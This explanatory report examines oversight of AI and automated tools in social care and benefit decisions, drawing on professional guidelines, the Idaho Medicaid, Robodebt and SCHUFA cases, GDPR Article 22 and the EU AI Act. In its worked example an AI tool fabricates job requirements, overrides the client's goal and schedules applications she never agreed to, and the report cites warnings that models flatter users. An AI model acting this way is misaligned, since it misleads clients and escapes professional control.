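The findings are also limited to the models tested. Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* says it is unclear which models councils use. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care* reports Google's response that Gemma had reached its third generation since the test. A newer version may be less biased, but Llama 3's result shows why a council needs to test the model it uses. Rickman has published his code, so councils and software companies can repeat the test on their own records.

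Like other disparities, this bias is hard to see in a single file. A social worker might confirm that the client lives alone and washes herself, and approve the text. To judge its emphasis, she would have to ask what a stranger would conclude from it about the client's needs, and whether she agrees with that conclusion.

### What professional bodies ask for

The Commission on Rehabilitation Counselor Certification (CRCC) certifies American counsellors who help disabled people find and keep work. ABVE's *Guidelines for Ethical AI Use in Forensic Vocational Evaluations* covers experts who assess a person's employability and earning capacity for legal cases. Both bodies want a professional to review what AI produces, but they differ on how much say the client should have.

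CRCC asks for active, specific and ongoing consent. The counsellor has to explain in plain language what information goes into the tool and what the tool will produce, and the client can refuse without penalty. The counsellor records the discussion in the case file and revisits consent if the tool or its use changes significantly. ABVE asks evaluators to disclose their use of AI but requires consent only "where applicable". Evaluators may be assessing the opposing party in a lawsuit, which might explain the looser wording.

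Some British councils allow AI transcription in assessments required by law if the client agrees and the worker reviews the result, while others ban it from such work. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute that consent was especially uncertain with children, some of whom disliked the recording device because police had recorded interviews with them before. Other social workers said they would not record a client with paranoia or schizophrenia because it could cause distress.

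In an experiment by Meers and colleagues, English carers read about a needs assessment in which the social worker took notes by hand, used AI and checked the summary, or used AI with no mention of a check. The carers rated the version that mentioned no check much worse on nearly every measure. They rated the checked AI version as more transparent than handwritten notes, but worse on privacy and on treating the client as a person. A professional's check therefore matters to clients' trust as well as to accuracy, although the carers were reading a made-up case and could not tell whether the check was any good.

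#### What a review has to include

Under CRCC's rules, counsellors have to judge a result against their ethical standards, their knowledge of the client and good practice in vocational rehabilitation before acting on it. This test is broader than the accuracy check in the Department of Health and Social Care's September 2026 guidance for English care providers. An accurate plan that ignores the client's wishes could pass the accuracy check but would fail CRCC's test.

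ABVE gives the most detailed guidance on evidence. It says evaluators should compare AI findings with those of established methods and confirm that the jobs a tool suggests really exist. It also encourages them to audit their tools every year or whenever a model changes. It bars AI from deciding on its own whether someone is disabled or employable.

British social workers still had little guidance when the Ada Lovelace Institute did its interviews. The Institute called on regulators and councils to agree when staff may use transcription tools in legally required work. *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, a summary of research for the regulator Social Work England, found that generative AI was the most common type of AI in social work. It describes benefits and challenges but doesn't set rules for checking drafts.

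#### Who answers for the errors

ABVE makes the evaluator solely responsible for every conclusion, however much AI contributed to it. CRCC likewise gives the counsellor final authority and accountability. In *Scribe and Prejudice*, Rowley quotes the Institute's findings that social workers in Britain already "assume full responsibility" for transcription tools. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that they could face professional or legal consequences for errors in AI-written case notes.

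Personal responsibility gives a professional a reason to read the draft carefully, but it cannot help her see a gender bias that appears only across hundreds of summaries. Bruff asked whether councils and the companies that build the underlying models should share responsibility. The English guidance gives care organisations one duty of their own, to ensure that their use of AI complies with data protection law.

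#### Tools that act by themselves

CRCC is the only one of these bodies to discuss agentic AI in any detail. Agentic systems plan and carry out steps towards a goal without a prompt for each one. CRCC's example is a system that monitors a client's progress towards their vocational goals, flags possible problems and suggests what to do about them. CRCC says this independence raises questions of safety, ethics and user control, but sets no separate procedure for it. Its general rule that a counsellor must evaluate the AI's output before any action still applies, so an agent should not contact an employer or change a plan until the counsellor has approved that step.

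ABVE's guidelines do not mention agentic tools. Their ban on automated conclusions would bar an agent from declaring someone unemployable, but it does not clearly cover an agent that sends out job applications. Transcription tools usually hold the draft until a worker signs it off. If an agent can act without approval, the agency would have to add that step itself.

### A vocational plan, line by line

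Suppose Leila, 38, has multiple sclerosis and worked as a restaurant cook for 12 years. Heat and long shifts now exhaust her. In a recorded meeting, she tells her rehabilitation counsellor that she wants to teach people to cook. An AI tool uses the transcript, her CV and a doctor's letter to draft a plan for her to become a data-entry clerk. The job fits her diagnosis because she could do it sitting down in a cool room at home.

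The counsellor checks each line of the draft:

| Line in the draft | What the counsellor finds | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| "Leila cannot stand at work." | The doctor wrote that she can stand for 30 minutes and then needs to sit | Restores the doctor's wording |
| "She has 12 years' experience as a cook." | This is true, but her CV says she also trained apprentices for five years | Adds the training experience |
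| "She prefers to work from home." | In the recording, Leila says only that she likes a quiet day at home after treatment | Deletes the line |
| "Her goal is a sedentary job." | Leila said she wanted to teach cooking | Writes the goal in Leila's words |
| "Data-entry clerks need a typing certificate. There are 14 local vacancies." | None of the employers asks for a certificate, and only five vacancies are still open | Corrects both claims |
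| "Recommended job: data-entry clerk." | The job suits her physical limits but not her goal | Discusses it with Leila alongside other options |
| "The system will send applications on Monday." | Leila has not agreed to apply | Stops the applications |

The doctor's letter and the CV are enough to correct the first two lines. For the next two, the counsellor needs the recording or a good memory of the meeting. She has to check the vacancies against sources outside the file, because AI can invent job requirements and salary figures, as CRCC warns.

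The counsellor cannot decide whether to accept the recommendation just by checking documents. She could correct every factual error in the draft and still send Leila into data entry, because nothing in the file rules it out. CRCC advises counsellors to encourage clients to reject a job match that seems too restrictive, but Leila can only do this if she sees the recommendation and knows there are alternatives.

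The counsellor therefore looks for teaching work that Leila could manage, and finds a part-time post at a college where the training kitchen has air conditioning and Leila could sit between demonstrations. The post requires a short teaching course, so the counsellor includes the course in the new plan and asks the college about rest breaks. Leila might still reasonably choose data entry because she needs a wage sooner, but she has to make that decision herself.

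If the counsellor is unsure whether data entry is a good choice, asking the same tool may not help. CRCC warns that AI models tend to agree with their users and can reinforce users' existing beliefs. A better precaution is to write down Leila's goals straight after the meeting, before opening the draft. The counsellor can then easily see that the plan never mentions teaching.

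## Explanations, complaints and appeals by clients

Clients can catch errors that professionals miss, because they know what they told the assessor and what help they need each day. Leila would have noticed at once that her draft plan left out teaching. But she could object only if somebody showed her the plan. A client who receives a number of care hours without an explanation also has little basis for challenging it.

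### What a client needs to challenge a result

Daniel, who lives alone with diabetes, gets 14 hours of care a week when he needs 21. To challenge this, he first needs a notice that states his hours, the date they take effect and the deadline for an appeal. The notice has to reach him before any care stops.

He also needs to know the reasons for the decision. A letter stating only that his hours "reflect his assessment" gives him nothing specific to dispute. A useful letter would state that he scored 12 points, that 10 to 14 points give 14 hours, and that the form had no questions about meals or medication. If he also had the completed form and the written rule, he or an adviser could check the calculation. Because his eyesight is poor, he may need someone to read the papers to him and prepare his case.

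The agency then reviews its own decision. If the reviewer enters the same answers into the same software, Daniel will get 14 hours again, and the agency can truthfully tell him that a review confirmed the result. What a review can correct depends on what the reviewer does differently:

| What the reviewer does | Misread answer | Coding mistake | Need the form leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tool again on the same answers | No | No | No |
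| Interviews the client again, then runs the tool | Yes | No | No |
| Recalculates the score from the written rule | No | Yes | No |
| Decides afresh, with power to set the hours | Yes | Yes, for this client | Yes |

If the review fails, Daniel may be able to go to an independent tribunal or a court. This helps him only if the tribunal or court can see the evidence and either change the result or order the agency to change it.

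### Idaho's unexplained budget cuts

Idaho's Medicaid programme for adults with developmental disabilities failed at nearly all of these steps. About 3,600 people used it to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor completed an inventory of their needs. Software then calculated a budget by starting from a fixed sum, the "constant", and adding or subtracting an amount for each answer in the inventory. For one client in 2011–12, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the calculation.

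The clients sued in January 2012. They alleged in their complaint that the state had lowered the benchmark budget from $54,965 to $24,476, Courthouse News reports. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the clients, the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets" and would not disclose its formula.

The first dispute was about the Department's notices, and Judge B. Lynn Winmill stopped the cuts because the notices did not explain them. The Department's next notices listed factors that might have changed a budget, but did not identify which ones had changed the client's. In 2014 Winmill extended his order to everyone on the programme, restoring more than $16 million in assistance, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*. A federal appeals court upheld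 the extension the following year (Willamette Law Online, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2015).

Winmill rejected a third version in 2016 over the wording of one tick-box. The box covered any change that the assessor had "observed or verified". An assessor who relied on someone else's remark could therefore tick it without saying what the remark was, and the client could not dispute a remark they had never heard. Winmill suggested separate boxes and a space for the explanation.

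### What the lawsuit revealed about the tool

The Department had built the tool from 3,512 client records from 2009 and 2010. It discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Another 643 had identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and some of the rest were incomplete or implausible, including one with a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, or 21% of the original 3,512. Winmill gave the unused share as 66%, which matches the figures only if the first 1,300 discarded records are excluded.

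The Department argued that the remaining sample was still statistically significant. Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and poor quality control. A large enough sample can still be unrepresentative, and the Department's own analyst had found one region substantially underrepresented.

Officials estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of clients an inadequate budget, which would be 360 to 540 people, but nobody had counted them. The Department also knew it should recalibrate the tool every year but had not done so. A manager testified that it had planned regular tests but stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit began, so the clients' challenge delayed the checks they wanted.

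Appeals could not make up for these faults. A manager reviewed the file and could raise a budget only if the client's "health and safety" required it, but neither the legislature nor the Department had defined that phrase. She gave no reasons to clients she refused. A hearing officer could later send a decision about the client's care plan back for reconsideration but could not change the budget.

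Clients also could not use the most important evidence, a 20-page booklet in which assessors rated their abilities and behaviour. Assessors copied the scores by hand onto worksheets, where a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The Department let clients look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at a hearing, because a publisher owned the copyright.

Few clients could have managed an appeal alone. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice, and that a hearing took two to four hours and preparing for it took many more. In 2009 the Department deleted the rule under which it paid coordinators to advocate for clients' unmet needs. By 2015, there were 859 clients who had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative. "I'm not aware that we do anything," the manager replied when asked how the Department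 made sure that people without an advocate could appeal.

### The ruling and the settlement

The US Constitution bars a state from taking away a person's property, including benefits they are entitled to, without due process (a fair procedure). To decide what is fair, a court weighs three things: what the person could lose; how likely the procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how far additional safeguards would reduce that risk; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

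In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived clients of their benefits arbitrarily. He therefore went further than the Arkansas courts, whose rulings against that state's formula concerned notice. He set no maximum error rate, but ordered the Department to submit four plans within 90 days:

- to let clients see the parts of the booklet they needed and use them in an appeal;
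- to find each client a competent helper before confirming a cut;
- to define "health and safety" and the evidence required to prove it;
- to improve the tool and test it regularly.

The clients won only in part. Winmill rejected their claim that the budget limits discriminated against people with developmental disabilities, and he left open whether cuts would push any of them into an institution.

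The two sides then settled, and Winmill approved the agreement in January 2017. The Department promised to replace the tool, and until then each client could keep the highest budget they had received since July 2011. National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* adds that clients could now copy the scoring booklet. The Department also agreed to train and pay coordinators to help with appeals, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

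The replacement has had the same secrecy problem. The Department chose the Supports Intensity Scale, an assessment that ACLU of Idaho says 20 other states and the District of Columbia used. Its publisher refused to release the user's manual. In August 2023 the court ruled that clients had to be able to get the manual, or information from it, when they had concerns about how an assessor had scored them. According to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023), the court offered the alternative of letting independent, trained assessors who had the manual assist clients. The publisher instead stopped working with Idaho.

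In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill held the Department in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline. He accepted that nobody seemed to have foreseen the dispute over the manual, but faulted the Department for postponing the launch without asking him for more time. In January 2026 the Department said it was back at "square one" in the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). An agency can avoid this by securing the right to disclose an assessment's manual before it signs the contract.

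### Why appeal figures mislead

Suppose an agency cuts the hours of 1,000 clients and 200 of the cuts are wrong. If 15% of the clients with wrong cuts appeal, and 5% of the other 800 do, there are 30 justified appeals and 40 unjustified ones. If the tribunal decides every case correctly, 30 of the 70 appeals (43%) succeed and 170 wrong cuts remain.

The 43% is more than twice the true error rate of 20%, and it reveals nothing about how many errors are left. All four agencies in this table made 200 wrong cuts:

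| Wrongly cut clients who appeal | Other clients who appeal | Appeals | Successful appeals | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 70 | 30 (43%) | 170 |
| 3% | 1% | 14 | 6 (43%) | 194 |
| 60% | 20% | 280 | 120 (43%) | 80 |
| 15% | 1% | 38 | 30 (79%) | 170 |

The success rate depends on the error rate, *e*, and on how much likelier wrongly cut clients are to appeal than the others. If that ratio is *r*, then

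success rate = *r* × *e* / (*r* × *e* + 1 − *e*).

In Idaho, staff used to reconsider budgets on request, and they raised 62% of those they reconsidered. Officials estimated that 10% to 15% of all budgets were inadequate. If both figures are right, clients with inadequate budgets were roughly 9 to 15 times as likely as others to seek reconsideration. The officials' estimate may have been too low, since the Department had never counted the inadequate budgets.

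Figures for Medicare Advantage have the same weakness. Insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests for advance approval of care in 2024. Patients or providers appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). That is about 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all refusals. Another 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged, and nobody knows how many were wrong. Some of the reversed refusals may have been correct on the evidence the insurer had, because the provider supplied missing documents only later.

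KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the latest reversal rate, 67% for 2025. This figure covers standard, non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers, so the drop from 80.7% does not show that refusals have become more accurate. The new rules require insurers to publish the percentage of appeals that succeed but not the number of appeals. An insurer could therefore report a rate of 0% either because it rejected every appeal or because it received none.

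Appeal rules also affect how often insurers reverse refusals. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care plans and private plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic review, and their insurers reversed only 47% and 43% of appealed refusals in 2025. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that insurers may review an appeal more carefully when they know an outsider will check their decision. A high reversal rate can therefore reflect a good appeals process as well as poor first decisions.

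### How Robodebt survived its defeats

An appeal can succeed for one client but leave the faulty rule in place for everyone else. Australia's Robodebt scheme often spread a welfare recipient's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If they claimed benefits in the second half and truthfully declared no income, the calculation could still produce a debt.

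In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that such averages did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal. Decisions at that level of the tribunal were not normally public, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily rely on them, and the notices continued. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated it as zero, which left the court with little to decide. The government did not concede that averaging was insufficient to prove a debt until November 2019, in a case brought by another recipient, Deanna Amato.

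Under Robodebt, cancelling a disputed debt was the right result for the person concerned, but it also let the government avoid a public ruling on the method. People who paid without appealing did not benefit from earlier successful appeals. The royal commission that reported on the scheme in 2023 recommended that officials identify tribunal decisions with wider legal or policy significance and bring them to the heads of their departments.

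### When an agency will not check

An Australian immigration case shows that an agency can hold proof of its own mistake and still refuse to look at it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes the case of "Mr D", who had applied for protection. One division of a tribunal overturned the refusal of his application and sent it back to the Department of Home Affairs. A second division then said that it had no jurisdiction over his case because the first had already dealt with it.

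The department's records included the second decision but not the reason for it. A computer system treated "no jurisdiction" as a sign that Mr D had never made a valid appeal, and in October 2023 it automatically and unlawfully cancelled the temporary visa that let him stay and work. His employer suspended him, and his family lost its only income for more than two months.

Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision, but officials told Mr D to apply for a new visa. They rejected his first application on the false ground that he had no protection claim pending. They rejected the second because nobody had revoked the cancellation, although the cancellation was the mistake he was asking them to fix. When he complained, the department said that it could not review a decision once made and that he should stop complaining. His third application succeeded.

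The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, concluded that agencies must accept that an automated result could be wrong and check it when someone raises a serious question. The department agreed to all six of his recommendations, including an apology and a review of its safeguards on automated decisions. The case concerns a visa and cannot show how often such mistakes happen in care, but a care agency can make the same mistake if it answers a complaint by consulting the record that the client says is wrong. Its staff need to check the original document, such as the assessor's notes or the doctor's letter, and have the authority to reverse the result.

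### From one complaint to a check of the whole tool

The cause of an error determines whether a successful complaint should lead to a wider check. If an assessor misheard one client, correcting that client's form may be enough. If the software ignores diabetes, it has probably given the wrong hours to every client with diabetes whose score is near a threshold. One confirmed case is then enough reason to recalculate all of those clients' scores, whether or not they complained.

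In the example of 1,000 cuts, suppose 12 of the 30 successful appeals result from the same coding mistake. If 15% of the people harmed by that mistake appealed, it harmed about 80 people. Correcting the software and recalculating everyone's hours would help the other 68 and reduce the remaining errors from 170 to 102. To notice the pattern, the agency has to record the cause of each error, not just whether the appeal succeeded. It should also do this when it settles a case or quietly corrects a result, since those cases may never reach a tribunal.

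Errors of judgement are harder to trace. Several complaints about the same assessor, question or diagnosis justify reviewing a sample of similar files, including those of clients who accepted the result. In Idaho, for example, the 859 clients without a guardian or a close relative at home were probably among the least likely to appeal, so a search based only on complaints would have missed many errors in their files.

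The Department looked at complaints to see whether its budgets were accurate, but a manager admitted that this was not "a real good process". A court ordered a plan for testing the tool only after 16 named plaintiffs sued. The Department had reason to begin such tests itself, because its staff were raising 62% of the budgets they reconsidered.

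## What the law requires of the human in the decision

Idaho's clients won their case under a general right to a fair procedure. The European Union also has a rule specifically for automated decisions, which agencies must follow whether or not anyone complains. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It covers fixed formulas as well as software that learns from data, and losing home care would easily count as a significant effect.

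### What Article 22 forbids

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated Article 22 as a general ban with exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights. A public care agency will usually need such a law, because it rarely has such a contract with the client, and consent is hardly free if refusing it means going without care. Most care decisions also use health data, for which Article 22 requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

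An organisation cannot avoid the ban on "solely" automated decisions merely by having an employee approve every result. The EU's data protection regulators state that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", in guidelines quoted by *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The American rules for Medicare Advantage address the same problem by requiring a qualified professional to review refusals based on medical necessity.

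### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores, gave a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions.

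The CJEU rejected this division of responsibility. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The score therefore played "a determining role", and the CJEU held that in those circumstances calculating it was already an automated decision under Article 22.

The court reasoned that there would otherwise have been a gap in the woman's legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it calculated the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally would not have that information. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on both the company that produces the score and the lender. The judgment also matters outside banking. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling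 on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by a group of British barristers, lists local government among the areas where automated decisions are now established.

People subject to automated decisions can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the CJEU held that the explanation must let the person understand which of their data the company used and how. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. Idaho's "trade secrets" defence would therefore not have settled the matter by itself in the EU.

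### A caseworker who almost always follows the score

Suppose a council buys a score that rates how much each applicant needs home care. A caseworker makes the final decision, and she refuses 294 of the 300 applicants with low scores. That 98% refusal rate is similar to the banks' almost automatic refusals. If she relies on the score to decide, the score itself is probably the real decision, and her signing off does not exempt it from Article 22.

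The percentage alone cannot settle the question, because she might have visited every applicant and reached the same conclusions herself. The council could test this by asking her to judge 100 low-scoring applicants before she sees their scores. If she refuses 95 without the scores, they change few outcomes. If she refuses only 60 without the scores but 98 with them, they change the outcome for about 38 of the 100. The SCHUFA judgment does not prescribe such a test, but the results would show how strongly she draws on the score. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests a similar exercise to check whether reviewers have enough room for their own judgement.

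The case for applying SCHUFA is clearest when an outside company decides how to calculate the score. A council that runs its own tool already holds the information a client needs, so the gap in legal protection that concerned the CJEU does not arise. The council's decision can still be solely automated if the caseworker adds nothing to it.

Formal authority is therefore a weak defence. In the Austrian dispute over job seekers, the court relied on the advisers' full authority to depart from the score. An Austrian ruling cited in the Dutch draft also requires the employment service to train and instruct its advisers so that they do not adopt results uncritically. If a care agency gives its caseworkers such authority but finds that they never use it, it has reason to doubt that its decisions are lawful.

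The council could give the caseworker enough time and information to make a real decision. Otherwise it needs a law that authorises the automation and includes safeguards, and a general permission may not be enough. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says in *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), an annex to a letter to the Dutch tax administration, that Dutch law allows public bodies to automate decisions but lacks the safeguards the GDPR requires. Each agency therefore has to check, process by process, whether other laws supply them.

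### What the Dutch regulator expects

The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, 2025). People who commented on the draft had wanted clearer definitions and practical examples, and asked what legal status the document would have (*Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst*, 2025).

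Under the test in the August letter, human intervention is meaningful if a person's assessment, rather than the computer's, determines the consequences. The reviewer needs access to all the relevant information, including anything the client adds, and must be able to take individual circumstances into account. They must also understand broadly how the tool reaches its result, be able to override it, and do so when necessary. If time pressure or a confusing system prevents this, the decision may still legally count as solely automated.

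The draft guide explains how a tool can narrow a reviewer's role without removing it. An official who visited a family at home could fit a solution to what she saw. She has less to decide if she now receives an online form and can only choose yes or no. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that the more people have to adapt to an algorithm, the more automated the decision becomes. It recommends letting reviewers contact the person about unusual entries. For instance, software might wrongly flag an address field as suspicious when it is empty because the address is protected.

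A right to human review afterwards does not lift the ban. According to the August letter, an agency cannot freely use profiling (automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour) just because someone can step in after the decision. For a care client, the chance to appeal against a cut therefore cannot make up for an unlawful decision to impose it.

The tax administration (Belastingdienst) shows how difficult it can be to prove that people are really deciding. It used more than 100 tools to select tax returns and other cases for extra attention. It reported human intervention for more than three-quarters of the tools and none for almost 15%, and it did not know about some of the rest. It had assessed the data protection risks of the surrounding process for fewer than 10% of the tools and had tested only a very small number for bias. In its reply, it listed the authority's concerns,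 including that human intervention was not always meaningful, or that the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to show that it was.

These tools also affect disabled people. The authority warned that someone with high care costs and a fairly low income could be singled out year after year because they claim large tax deductions. One check may be a minor burden, but repeated checks can affect a person significantly even if a human makes every final decision. In a case that reached an Amsterdam court in 2023, the software selected a woman's return partly because her deductions for care and transport costs were high relative to her income. It also took into account that the tax administration had corrected her return for an earlier year.

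### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than Article 22 by regulating how developers build a tool and how agencies prepare to use it. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities, or others acting for them, use it to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim that help. According to the Act's preamble, this is because people who apply for or receive such help typically depend on it and are in a vulnerable position.

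Four of its duties matter most here:

| Duty | Who must fulfil it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight by design (Article 14) | The developer | Reviewers can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret results, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system |
| Competent overseers (Article 26) | The agency using the system | The agency assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
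| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and private providers of public services | Before first use, the agency describes who the system will affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong |
| Explanation (Article 86) | The agency using the system | A client who considers that a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can learn what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision |

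Article 14 of the EU AI Act prevents the developer from leaving oversight entirely to the agency. If a system displays only a number, even a well-trained caseworker will struggle to interpret it. But the Act doesn't set a minimum share of wrong results that reviewers must catch, so a system could let them reverse any result without anyone knowing how many errors they would notice.

The GDPR guarantees information about a tool's logic mainly when the decision is solely automated. Article 86 of the AI Act also lets a client ask for an explanation when a caseworker made the decision based on the output of a high-risk system. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, a law firm's summary of separate Dutch draft guidance on automated decisions under the GDPR, says an explanation should help people check their data and challenge the result, which a letter that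 only names the software would not do.

Much care software may fall outside the high-risk category. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so a formula like Missouri's would probably not count as AI, although the GDPR would cover it if it were used in the EU. A transcription tool may also fall outside the category because it does not itself assess eligibility, even if a biased summary later influences that assessment. A child protection score is a less clear case because it helps decide whether to investigate a family, not whether to grant a benefit.

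These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used in decisions about public assistance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, which could include a medical device that assesses a stroke patient's movements. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. Until the new duties apply, Article 22 remains the main EU rule on the caseworker's part in the decision.

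### The UK and the Council of Europe

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Article 22 from February 2026. Organisations can now automate many significant decisions if they tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

The stricter rules still apply to decisions based wholly or partly on health data or other sensitive information. An English council therefore needs explicit consent or a suitable legal basis to let software alone set a client's hours of care from a health assessment. It could automate the calculation of a client's contribution to the cost of care under the looser rules if it used only the client's income and savings.

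The Act also makes meaningful human involvement a statutory test. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count. British courts can take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned in 2020 guidance that the rules still apply to a decision that a person has merely "rubber-stamped". The guidance interprets the old Article 22, so a council cannot use it alone to work out what the new law allows, but its warning about approval without scrutiny fits the new definition.

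The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and includes the UK. In a declaration of 17 March 2021, its Committee of Ministers drew attention to the need for human oversight to reduce or avoid errors in decisions about social services made with the help of computers or AI. The Council of Europe also calls for effective arrangements to protect vulnerable people from serious or irreparable harm. For a client who cannot wash or eat without help, this could mean continuing care while an appeal is pending. The declaration is a political statement and gives clients no new right to enforce this in court.

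### Ben Green's criticism

All these rules assume that a suitable person, given the right conditions, can correct a tool's mistakes. Green (2022) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement of a particular result, so his criticism does not cover audits or public control of a whole system.

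Green's main objection is that most research finds people bad at overseeing algorithms. They follow wrong advice, reject correct advice and often fail to benefit from explanations. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's screeners caught many errors but regards them as an exception.

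Green also argues that a requirement for human review can make a bad tool seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular because there is no reason to use a score that must not change the sentence, since it can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

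The promise of human oversight can also shift blame onto junior staff. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise but, when people criticised it, described it as a "second opinion" that an adviser would check. An agency that argues this way can credit the tool for good results and blame bad ones on an adviser who did not choose the tool, design it or set her own workload.

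Green is also wary of treating frequent disagreement as proof of real oversight. According to both the EU guidelines and the British guidance of 2020, a process may count as solely automated if people agree with the tool too often. But a reviewer who overrides an accurate tool just to show her independence will mostly replace correct results with wrong ones. If a tool needs many overrides, Green thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it, and the EDPS takes a similar view.

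#### Justify the tool first

As an alternative, Green proposes "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm in an important decision, an agency would have to explain in writing why using one is appropriate. It would also need evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

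The AI Act's impact assessment requires an agency to describe its oversight arrangements and send the results to a regulator. The agency does not have to seek the public's approval or show that its reviewers catch errors. It could therefore comply by naming a trained reviewer without ever testing whether that person catches errors.

More recent evidence from child protection weakens Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms but supports his demand for proof. In the Colorado and Pennsylvania trials, children did better when staff could see a risk score, although neither trial measured how often staff caught wrong scores. Researchers learned of the benefit only because the counties let them compare decisions made with and without the score. Public review has had mixed results. In Missouri, it revealed that a draft formula would have excluded far more people than officials intended,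 but Amsterdam continued with its welfare tool after a residents' council advised against it.

### Reasons to keep a person in the decision

Green does not want governments to replace human oversight with fully automatic decisions. There are also reasons to involve a person even if doing so does not make decisions more accurate on average.

A human decision-maker can be held accountable. A client can ask an official why she reached a decision, and a court can examine her reasons. Software cannot take responsibility for a refusal. CAIDP, a campaign group that commented on the Dutch draft, says that human intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable". To avoid the scapegoating that Green describes, the reviewer should answer for her own judgement, and the agency should answer for the tool and her working conditions. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens likewise says that ultimate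 responsibility should stay with the organisation.

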